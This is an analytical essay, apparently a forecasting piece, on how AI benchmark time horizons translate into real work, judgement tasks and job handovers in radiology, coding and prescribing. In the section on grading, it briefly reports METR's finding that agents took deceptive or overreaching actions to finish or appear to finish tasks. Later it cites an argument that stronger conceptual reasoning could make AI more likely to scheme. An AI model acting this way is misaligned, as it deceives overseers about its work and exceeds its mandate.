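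Because the curve is so flat, the formula above gives a pooled 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Neither number is much use to an employer. A flat curve also makes the horizon grow quickly, because a small rise in success rates moves the 50% point to much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's 3.6.

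Over 24 months, that would multiply the horizon by about 470. The same progress looks modest when measured as a success rate. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so if a model succeeds at 70% of 90-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025, a model two years later would succeed at 82% to 84%. For text-based work of this kind, extrapolating the success rate gives a far more useful forecast than extrapolating the horizon.

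Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030, depending on the task's length, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality, 85% to 96% at the level of an average worker, and 78% to 91% above that level. They treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the fast progress of 2026, so the projection could also be too low.

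### Why work is harder than the test

Missing context accounts for a good deal of the gap. An employee knows which database is out of date and which colleague to ask, while an agent usually starts without this knowledge. Agents do well when they can get it. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at fixing problems with the company's internal systems. Several teams there held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The gap can therefore close quickly wherever a company has written this knowledge down and given its agents access.

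Unclear instructions are harder to fix, because the person asking often doesn't know exactly what they want until they see a draft. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways that METR's researchers acknowledge their tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring rules out most open-ended requests, few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes while the agent works. When the researchers rated their tasks for this kind of "messiness", no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

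Those models date from early 2025 or before. In the same study, success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidy ones. Witkin concludes that the chart's flaws can't be fixed, but the similar rate of improvement suggests that messiness delays AI's success at a task more than it prevents it.

Some faults don't show up in automatic tests. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes much worse code than today's models, attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the work by hand, none of it was ready to use as it stood, because of gaps in the documentation, the agent's own tests and the code quality. Fixing a solution that had passed would have taken a developer another 20 to 30 minutes.

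Work also has to meet all its requirements at once. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and an AI meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To meet all 20 half the time, it would have to meet each one 96.6% of the time. When the success rate on each requirement is already high, a small increase in it therefore produces a large increase in usable work. A model that has scored 65% for a year could become acceptable rather suddenly.

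An agent can be worth using long before that. Suppose it succeeds 46% of the time on a task that takes a person three hours, and the person checks its work and does the task from scratch whenever it fails. If checking takes half an hour, the average is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of almost a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worth using. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents, even though those interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

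### How many months to add

Readers can convert the gap between test scores and success in real work into months and add them to a date read off METR's chart, just as they can with the gap between 50% and 80% success. The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Comparison | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's ratio for Google, 80% success | 41× | 19 months |
| Naam's ratio for OpenAI, 80% success | 33× | 18 months |
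| GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours against OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours, 50% success | 18× | 15 months |
| OpenAI's 80% ratio if a fifth of tasks were impossible | 12× | 13 months |
| OpenAI's 80% ratio, converted to newcomers' time | 2–7× | 3–10 months |

The rows are alternative estimates of the same gap, so adding them would count it several times. The right row depends on how the claim describes the task. A delay of 13 to 19 months is reasonable if the claim means work that takes an experienced employee eight hours, but 3 to 10 months may be enough if those eight hours are for a capable newcomer.

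For a claim about experienced employees' work to come true within 24 months, the benchmark trend would then have to reach the required level within the next five to 11 months. This assumes that AI improves as fast at real work as on the benchmark. If its horizon at work doubles only every five months, as OpenAI's 50% figures suggest, closing a 33-fold gap would take 25 months. Even AI that reached the required level on the benchmark today would miss the deadline at work.

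## Long tasks that need judgement: why extrapolation often fails

Adding months to a date read off METR's chart assumes that AI's success at real work follows a similar upward trend, only later. For tasks that need judgement, such as choosing a research direction or setting a company's strategy, there is often no such trend to extrapolate. Most of the evidence about AI's progress comes from tasks that need little judgement.

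### Long is not the same as hard to judge

The longest tasks on METR's chart are not necessarily the ones that need judgement. A month-long programming task is still easy to check if it has a thorough set of tests. Choosing which of two studies to run may take only an hour, but it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

| | Quick to check | Slow or contentious to check |
|---|---|---|
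| Takes an hour or less | Fixing a bug that a test has exposed | Choosing which of two studies to run |
| Takes weeks or more | Rewriting a large program so that it behaves like the original | Running a research programme |

AI already does well at some long tasks that need little strategic judgement. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, asks agents to recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. They also found security flaws and made programs run faster, doing work that would take people days or weeks. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement.

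A single model can produce both results. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

A growing time horizon is therefore good evidence about the left-hand column of the table and much weaker evidence about the right.

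### Learning without a quick score

Reinforcement learning, which drove much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics, needs a score for every attempt at a problem, and it works best when the scores are reliable. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure which of two ways of planning experiments is better. A grader who picks the better plan 95% of the time needs one comparison, but one who is right only 60% of the time has to compare about 65 pairs of plans and go with the majority.

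More comparisons help only if the grader's mistakes are random. If graders tend to prefer confident writing, extra comparisons just teach the model to sound more confident. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. A better test can expose the deception on a programming task, but on a judgement task the grader may be able to see only whether the work appears successful.

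Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. We would expect this difference if being able to score answers quickly drives progress. It is weak evidence, though, because few long-running measures cover other kinds of tasks.

Even a perfectly reliable score is of limited use if it is rarely available. A set of tests that takes a minute to run could produce about 500,000 results a year, one after another. Monthly sales figures provide 12 a year, and a research direction that takes three years to evaluate provides only one result in that time. A company could have an AI choose a thousand directions at once, but it would have to pay for a thousand research programmes, and it would have replaced the model by the time the results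 came in.

Developers could instead train a model on past decisions whose results are now known, but the historical record mostly covers the options people chose. A research funder knows how the studies it funded turned out, but seldom learns what the rejected ones would have found. A model trained on that record could become good at predicting which funded studies succeed and still be unable to tell whether the funder was right to reject the others.

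### Mistakes nobody notices

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong, and judgement tasks give it few signs that it has. If an agent has a chance e of making a serious mistake at each step, and catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps successfully is:

> probability of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and none caught, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Catching mistakes changes the result dramatically:

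| Share of mistakes caught | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Programming mistakes are often easy to notice because the program crashes or a test fails. When an agent picks the wrong measure of success at the start of a research project, as Mythos 5 did, no crash or failed test reveals the mistake, and the agent can do every later step perfectly and still produce a useless report.

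In this model, an agent that catches 90% of its mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long as one that catches none, even though both make mistakes equally often. A time horizon measured on tasks with tests could therefore be several times too long for work without tests. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents do much worse on their colleagues' tasks than one would expect from METR's chart.

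The formula is too pessimistic for much ordinary work, because it assumes that every uncaught mistake ruins the task. It also suggests that performance on long judgement tasks could jump if models get much better at checking their own work. An agent that went from catching half its mistakes to catching 90% could handle tasks five times as long, even if it made mistakes just as often.

### When the result comes after the deadline

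Suppose a good choice of research direction takes three years to show results, and someone claims that AI will make these choices better than the best scientists by December 2028. Even if the claim were true, nobody could show it in December 2028, because the latest choices anyone could judge would date from December 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was under five hours.

A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities that AI will be better and that a fair comparison will have shown it to be better. For a task whose results take three years to appear, the probability of a demonstration within 24 months is close to zero, however much AI improves.

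The delay also makes the extrapolation longer. The newest point on a chart of three-year results would describe a model from December 2023, so a forecast for December 2028 would have to extend the line by 60 months instead of 24. If a forecaster is unsure whether the horizon doubles every 3.6 months or every 4.9, the two resulting forecasts differ by a factor of 3.4 after 24 months and by a factor of 21 after 60.

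Most fields have no data from a comparison of AI and people that began in 2023, so forecasters turn to proxies, which are quick tests meant to stand in for the long-term outcome. They usually ask experts what they think of the AI's judgement now, without waiting to see whether it was right.

### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included a few tasks that need judgement in METR's update on how well AI can do AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR staff scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

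The models fell short of people at scoring the arguments. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough for METR to use, but adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had scored "clearly below the bar".

These accounts are compatible if a design can be good enough to take seriously but still not worth a researcher's time to run. On this reading, AI had produced nothing that METR wanted to use, but it had improved a good deal in a year.

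It's hard to extrapolate from that improvement because we can't calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", and we don't know how much further a design has to improve before METR would use it. Progress from obviously bad to nearly acceptable may also be much easier than from nearly acceptable to excellent.

The result is also hard to interpret without a human baseline, because researchers reject many of their own ideas. "None was useful" would be stronger evidence that AI trails people if METR's staff would adopt half of each other's proposals than if they would adopt one in 30. Neither press account gives that rate. The staff's scores are also predictions, because whether an evaluation was a good idea depends partly on what people learn from running it.

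The arguments task requires what people in the field call conceptual reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) describes this as roughly the philosophy-like reasoning needed for problems where no one can run an experiment or write a proof. METR has tested new models on a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which was one of the five tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September (METR, 2026).

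LMCA was also one of the few tests METR ran on Claude Mythos 5.1. Another was Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. For the same assessment, Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Tests of tasks that need judgement are scarce even for an organisation looking for them. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal).

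The next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Predicting scientific advances

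Good research judgement requires some sense of what is likely to work. Researchers can test whether a model has this sense, without waiting years, by asking it about discoveries made after its training data end.

Wu, Lu and colleagues built such a test, CUSP, from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). The model has to predict whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of four approaches will achieve it and when the result will appear. It also has to describe how it would try to achieve the advance.

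People beat GPT-4o at predicting scientific advances, but GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current models. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? | 51.9% right | 49.1% right | 50% by chance, 57% by always saying no |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 53.0% right | 79.2% right | 25% by chance |
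| Propose an approach | 3.3 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| When will the result appear? | 26 months too late | 6.5 months too late | – |

(The dates are median errors.) After almost two years of progress, GPT-5.4 was far better than GPT-4o at recognising a promising approach but no better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen. Taken at face value, the second result strongly supports the view that judgement isn't improving.

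But those questions may be a bad test of judgement. GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time even on events from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. If a model can't answer a question about the past, its failure on a similar question about the future may have little to do with forecasting.

One example shows what could be going wrong. GPT-5.4 was asked whether, by December 2025, a study would show that compounds acting on the opioid receptor in a particular way strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by that date, but the finding did appear. Many sensible scientists would have given the same answer, since most very specific predictions of this kind fail.

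The improvement in predicted dates is also smaller than it looks. GPT-4o had to predict events up to 29 months after its training data ended, while GPT-5.4 had to predict only seven months ahead. Every dated event in the test had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who thinks an advance could come any time between 2025 and 2030 will look too late, because the test leaves out any advances that come later.

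The proposals are more informative. Wu and colleagues scored them on several qualities, including specific detail and how closely they matched the method that eventually worked. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 out of 10, while the score for matching the successful method rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A plan that differs from the successful one may still be good, because several methods can solve the same problem. Still, someone who judged these plans by their detail would have overestimated how much the model's judgement had improved.

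Giving the models access to earlier scientific literature helped, but the task remained difficult. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the scores measure what AI could do nine months ago.

### The case that the gap will close soon

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that AI is just a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and is catching up. Many people infer from results like these that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming while the need for judgement holds it back elsewhere. Todd thinks they are confusing worse performance with slower improvement.

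The best evidence for this comes from LMCA. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, collected over a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, then compared experts' scores for each argument with those given by AI models. AI has improved steadily and quickly for three years, and Todd projects that it will match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. Results are similar on RedwoodBench, in which models comment on draft notes about AI alignment research and people grade the comments.

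Todd also cites TasteVal, the research-planning benchmark whose human baseline was set by 24 experienced people, who were paid to take part. The model being tested designs experiments to work out, for example, how best to adapt an AI model to a particular task. A model with better research taste designs more efficient experiments, so it needs less computing power to reach the same result. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026, about when METR thinks Anthropic's research sped up.

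Other examples come from ordinary work and culture:

- GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of Harvey's legal assignments in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Spending on legal AI roughly tripled during the year.
- Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, Griffin said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance had needed weeks or months to do.
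- About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they earn about 10% of book revenue.
- In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI's writing to that of famous authors over half the time.

Todd gives two reasons for this broad progress. First, verifiability is a matter of degree, so developers can use the same training methods on tasks that are harder to check, though it takes longer. Second, skills transfer, so a model that learns to reason about mathematics also gets better at reasoning about law.

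Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, makes a similar argument about AI research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented to improve translation but proved useful for almost everything. Developers first built reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. If AI can find other methods this general, it may not need separate training for each kind of judgement.

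Finding such methods may itself be a verifiable task. Patel points out that researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel's list shows that good measures of general ability exist, but it doesn't include a measure of how well a model picks questions worth asking.

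Patel also admits that skills have transferred unevenly so far: GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor.

Todd expects that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify. That means late 2030, two years after the deadline for a 24-month forecast made today. A more efficient learning algorithm could bring the date forward, and Todd thinks AI could find one in as little as a year. So even for someone who thinks the gap is closing fast, superhuman judgement by December 2028 depends on such a discovery as well as on the trend. Todd also allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

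But Todd is right on the main point. METR's result for Opus 5.5 doesn't show that judgement is improving slowly. If anything, it shows that judgement is improving quickly. A forecaster who assumes AI will still be "clearly below the bar" in two years is ignoring the only trend available.

### Do the proxies measure judgement?

*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of language model benchmarks, recommends that designers define what they want to measure, measure only that, and justify the link between the test and what it is meant to measure. The skill in dispute is choosing well between options when nobody will know the right answer for years. The table compares this skill with what each test requires.

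| Test | What the AI does | What decides the score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Scores other people's arguments | Agreement with experts | Thinking of the argument, and being right when experts are wrong |
| RedwoodBench | Comments on research notes | Human graders | Whether the comments led to better research |
| TasteVal | Plans experiments towards a set goal | The result for the computing power used | Choosing the goal |
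| METR's design task | Proposes AI evaluations | METR's staff | What people would learn by running them |
| CUSP | Predicts scientific advances | What happened | Which advances are worth pursuing |

LMCA can show that AI agrees with experts, but it is badly suited to showing that AI is better than they are. Suppose the experts give an argument 7 out of 10 and a model correctly gives it 3 because of a flaw they all missed. The model would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A model could also score well by learning which arguments these experts tend to like, rather than how to judge which are sound.

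Parity on LMCA in the first half of 2028 is still a reasonable forecast for the benchmark itself. AI would match the experts by December 2028 even if progress slowed to between 54% and 79% of its recent pace. Progress could slow more than that as AI nears parity, as it did on SuperGLUE. Lewis's objection also applies, because the final few points on LMCA may take more progress than the earlier ones.

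Developers may also change the trend deliberately. A group of safety researchers has argued that they should make AI better at conceptual reasoning, in the hope that it will help with safety research. williawa replies that current AI is safe in large part because it is weak at this, and that removing the weakness would make AI more likely to scheme against people. If developers take up the proposal, LMCA scores could rise faster than the trend, but some of the gain might come from training on tasks like those in the test.

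TasteVal comes closest to measuring research judgement because it scores experiments by whether they produce a better result, not by what experts think of them. But it can do this because it gives the model a goal to measure its progress against. Mythos 5 went wrong earlier, when it had to decide for itself what success meant. A scientist who plans excellent experiments on an unimportant question would still score very well on TasteVal.

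The commercial examples are weaker. If 20% of books earn 10% of the revenue, they earn on average about 44% as much per book as the rest. This suggests AI has done more to make books cheaper to produce than to make them better. Griffin's change of mind is striking, but it is one person's account of one firm. Todd's two figures for Harvey's benchmark appear to come from different versions of the test, so the change of version may explain part of the rise from zero to 16%.

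Still, these scores probably have something to do with judgement. Universities and employers usually assess people's judgement by whether they agree with experts, and they don't wait ten years before deciding whether a scientist is promising. Improvement on several imperfect tests is better evidence than improvement on any one of them, because the tests have different faults.

To find out how useful the proxies are, someone has to check them against outcomes that take years to appear. The 24 people who took TasteVal are researchers, so a follow-up in 2029 could check whether those with the best scores did the most useful research. Developers could also record which real research proposals today's models choose, including some that people would reject, then fund a random sample of the proposals and compare the results later. A study like that would be expensive and would come too late for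 a forecast about 2028, but without one, the question will still be unresolved then.

Until such results exist, a forecaster can give better than even odds that AI will match the experts on LMCA by December 2028. The odds that AI will actually be better than the best researchers at choosing what to study should be much lower. Because no chart shows that ability, a forecaster has to base those odds mostly on how far skills transfer between kinds of task.

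## When a task that AI can do is handed over to it

People may keep doing a task for years after it is clear that AI can do it. A forecast therefore needs separate dates for when AI can do the task and when it takes the task over. Radiology is an example of how far apart those dates can be.

### Radiology since 2016

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that "it might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates the prediction about AI from the advice about training, and the two have turned out very differently.

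The prediction soon looked right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. It was free and ran on an ordinary graphics card. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

But pneumonia is one disease, and a radiologist has to notice whatever else is on the scan. Mousa also reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital. So it is hard to name the year in which AI could read scans as well as a radiologist. It could do so for one disease on one test in 2017, but only a good deal later for the mix of cases in an ordinary hospital.

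The advice turned out badly. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when the profession was short of people. American programmes offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so the real increase was roughly a tenth. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average of $571,000 for 2025. The two averages may come from different surveys, so the difference isn't good evidence of a pay rise.

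The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* cites an American College of Radiology study that projects a growing workforce through 2055.

O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cite a popular statistic that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners, which is a different job from the radiologist's, and CheXNet was never going to replace them. The shortage does suggest that demand for scans is strong.

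In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that his 2016 remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The correction is fair, but a hospital deciding in 2016 how many radiologists to train needed the timing to be right.

### Which of a radiologist's tasks AI took over

Kay Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) lists what AI now does in the reading room. According to CNN, AI also enhances images and helps summarise reports.

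| Task | What AI does | What the radiologist still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which scan to read first | Moves urgent scans up the queue | Reads them |
| Measuring tumours | Takes the measurements | Checks them |
| Finding abnormalities | Flags suspicious areas | Decides what they are |
| Writing the report | Summarises, and sometimes drafts an interpretation | Corrects and signs it |
| Advising other doctors, talking to patients, teaching | Little | Nearly all of it |

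Only the tasks in the first two rows come close to being automated, and they were never most of the job. By Mousa's figures, radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images, and only 48% use AI.

If AI did all the interpretation, it would free only 36% of a radiologist's time. If it halved the time spent on interpretation, each scan would need 82% of the work it needs now, assuming that the other tasks grow in line with the number of scans. The same staff could then handle 22% more scans. Rising demand from an ageing population could use up that gain without any radiologist losing a job.

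Breast screening is where AI has come closest to taking over some of the reading. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial there of about 80,000 women, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. The riskiest went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The number of human readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers as under the usual system. But the AI replaced only some of the second readings, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

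Some hospital managers want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, replies that AI isn't ready and that replacement would shift the risk to patients. Katz's claim may well be right for screening mammograms, where the evidence is strongest, but it is much harder to support for the rest of a radiologist's job.

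### Code and customer service

Programming work has shifted to AI much faster. AI wrote over 30% of Google's code in April 2025 and most of the company's production code by October 2026, although a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes.

The two percentages measure different tasks. "Most" refers to typing the code, which is now largely automated. The 88% refers to getting a change made, which includes deciding what to change and noticing when the agent has gone wrong. At most 12% of changes meet the stricter standard. This is consistent with Naam's figures, which imply an internal task horizon of only about nine minutes for Google. Someone who heard only one of the percentages would think the handover was nearly finished or had barely begun, depending on which one they heard.

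Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that the remaining part can't be handed over at all. Creating code has become much cheaper, but someone has to understand a program to be responsible for it, and Ewerlöf thinks nobody can delegate that understanding. This seems too strong as a general rule, because companies already rely on plenty of software that no current employee understands, and they manage by testing it. The argument is more persuasive for a payment system than for a page that shows the lunch menu.

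Handing over only part of a task to AI can still speed up the work. Google's AI chief credits AI with some of the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

A company can also partly reverse a handover. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant for customer service in early 2024 and announced that it had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the pursuit of lower costs had hurt quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again while keeping the assistant in use.

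The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in the United States in 2024 and projects a 5% fall by 2034. These totals may hide a sharper change among new workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service and software development. Their employment had fallen by 13% relative to that of workers of the same age in less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the exposed occupations had held steady or grown. Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so a handover can be well under way before it shows in total employment. Other changes since 2022, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the fall among young workers.

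### Utah's staged handover

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and supervision loosens as it treats more people:

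| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample |

The important step comes at patient 101, when a prescription first takes effect before a doctor has seen it. From then on, AI does the task in the full sense, although a person still audits the results.

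How much the first two stages can prove is a matter of arithmetic. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

| Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A possible error rate of 3% may be tolerable for acne cream, particularly as a physician reviews the next 400 decisions, but it would be reckless for blood thinners. The same staged design would need many more patients for a drug that can kill, and more time if the harm takes months to appear.

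The pilot's stages depend on patient numbers, so a busy service could pass all of them in weeks. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. A narrow task can be handed over quickly once a regulator has created a route, and most of the delay comes before the route exists.

### Why people keep the task

Part of the delay is legal. In the United States, a licensed doctor must sign a radiology report, even if software helped write it. If the doctor misses a tumour, the patient can sue the doctor, who has insurance. Mousa describes malpractice policies that exclude diagnoses made by software alone. A hospital that removed the radiologist would therefore save a salary but take on a risk it might not be able to insure.

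The next obstacle is checking the AI's work. If an AI reads 99 scans in 100 correctly but doesn't flag the one it gets wrong, a radiologist has to look at all 100 to catch the error, and the hospital saves very little. An AI that was right less often but reliably flagged its doubtful cases could save much more. The Swedish trial reduced its readings in roughly this way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the same problem in science, where agents may soon produce ideas faster than anyone can validate them.

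Kay Wu observes that delegating a task safely also requires understanding it well enough to recognise the AI's mistakes. Radiologists gain that understanding by reading scans, so a hospital that gives all the easy scans to AI may have to find another way to train the people who supervise it.

Organisations then have to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that electricity did little for factories' productivity for decades, until owners redesigned the whole layout around it. Something similar may be starting in software. In *Complexity and Creativity in Software Engineering*, Mortimer (2026) argues that managers should stop reviewing AI's code line by line and put the effort into detailed tests. If a company keeps its old review process while AI writes five times as much code, work will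 wait for reviewers instead of programmers.

Many tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the job. While reading a scan, a radiologist may remember last week's conversation with the surgeon or decide that the patient needs a different scan. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs.

### Estimating the delay

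Four cases give a rough idea of how long a handover takes. The table adds one that began in 2016, when the Google algorithm described earlier matched eye specialists at detecting diabetic retinopathy. In April 2018 the US regulator cleared a different system, IDx-DR, to screen for the disease without a doctor interpreting the photograph. A billing code for such tests followed in 2021.

| Task | AI did well in tests | Handover | Delay |
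|---|---|---|---|
| Answering Klarna's customers | March 2023 (release of GPT-4) | Two-thirds of chats, early 2024 | About 1 year |
| Writing Google's production code | December 2024 (o3 fixed about 72% of test bugs) | Most of it, by October 2026 | Up to 22 months |
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | Late 2016 | Legal in 2018, billing code in 2021 | 1½ to 4 years |
| Finding pneumonia on chest X-rays | 2017 | Radiologists still sign the reports | Over 9 years |

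The starting dates for Klarna and Google are stand-ins, since nobody tested AI on those companies' own work at the time. If GPT-4 were used as the start for Google as well, Google's delay would grow to three and a half years. The end dates are also lenient about what counts as a handover, because a billing code doesn't mean that many clinics use the system, and most of Google's code changes still involve a person. There are only four cases, chosen because they are well known, so an average of their delays wouldn't be reliable.

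In these cases, AI took over a large part of the work within one to two years where an employer controlled it and could repair mistakes cheaply. Where the law required a licensed person, the delay ranged from over a year to more than nine. A forecaster should predict a handover of the first kind within 24 months only if they expect AI to do well in tests within the next year. For the second kind, they should look for a regulator that has already opened a legal route to the handover, as Utah's has.

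These delays start from test results, so they already include the time AI needs to get from good test scores to good work. Adding the 3 to 19 months calculated earlier for that gap would count some months twice.

### What adoption surveys count

Surveys mostly measure whether people use AI, which is a much weaker condition than handing a task over to it. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the latest Census Bureau figures for American businesses. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers profits.

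| Survey | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A business that used AI in the previous two weeks | About 25% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | An employee who uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey | A company that reports any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

Gallup's two numbers come from the same people in the same quarter and differ more than threefold only because they use different thresholds. The Census figure has a different weakness, which is that it counts a shop whose owner once asked a chatbot to word a sign the same as a company whose support desk runs on AI. It also varies widely by industry, with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms using AI.

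None of these surveys asks whether a person still does the task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research directly. Google's 88% is a direct measure of automation, and hardly any other employer publishes one.

McKinsey's 37% had not risen since its previous survey. This may be because checking and reorganising use up most of the early savings, though companies may also be bad at tracing profits to AI.

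### Whether better AI would shorten the delay

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They don't treat the obstacles to faster change as permanent. For example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They start from that delay and ask whether regulators and researchers could speed up the trials.

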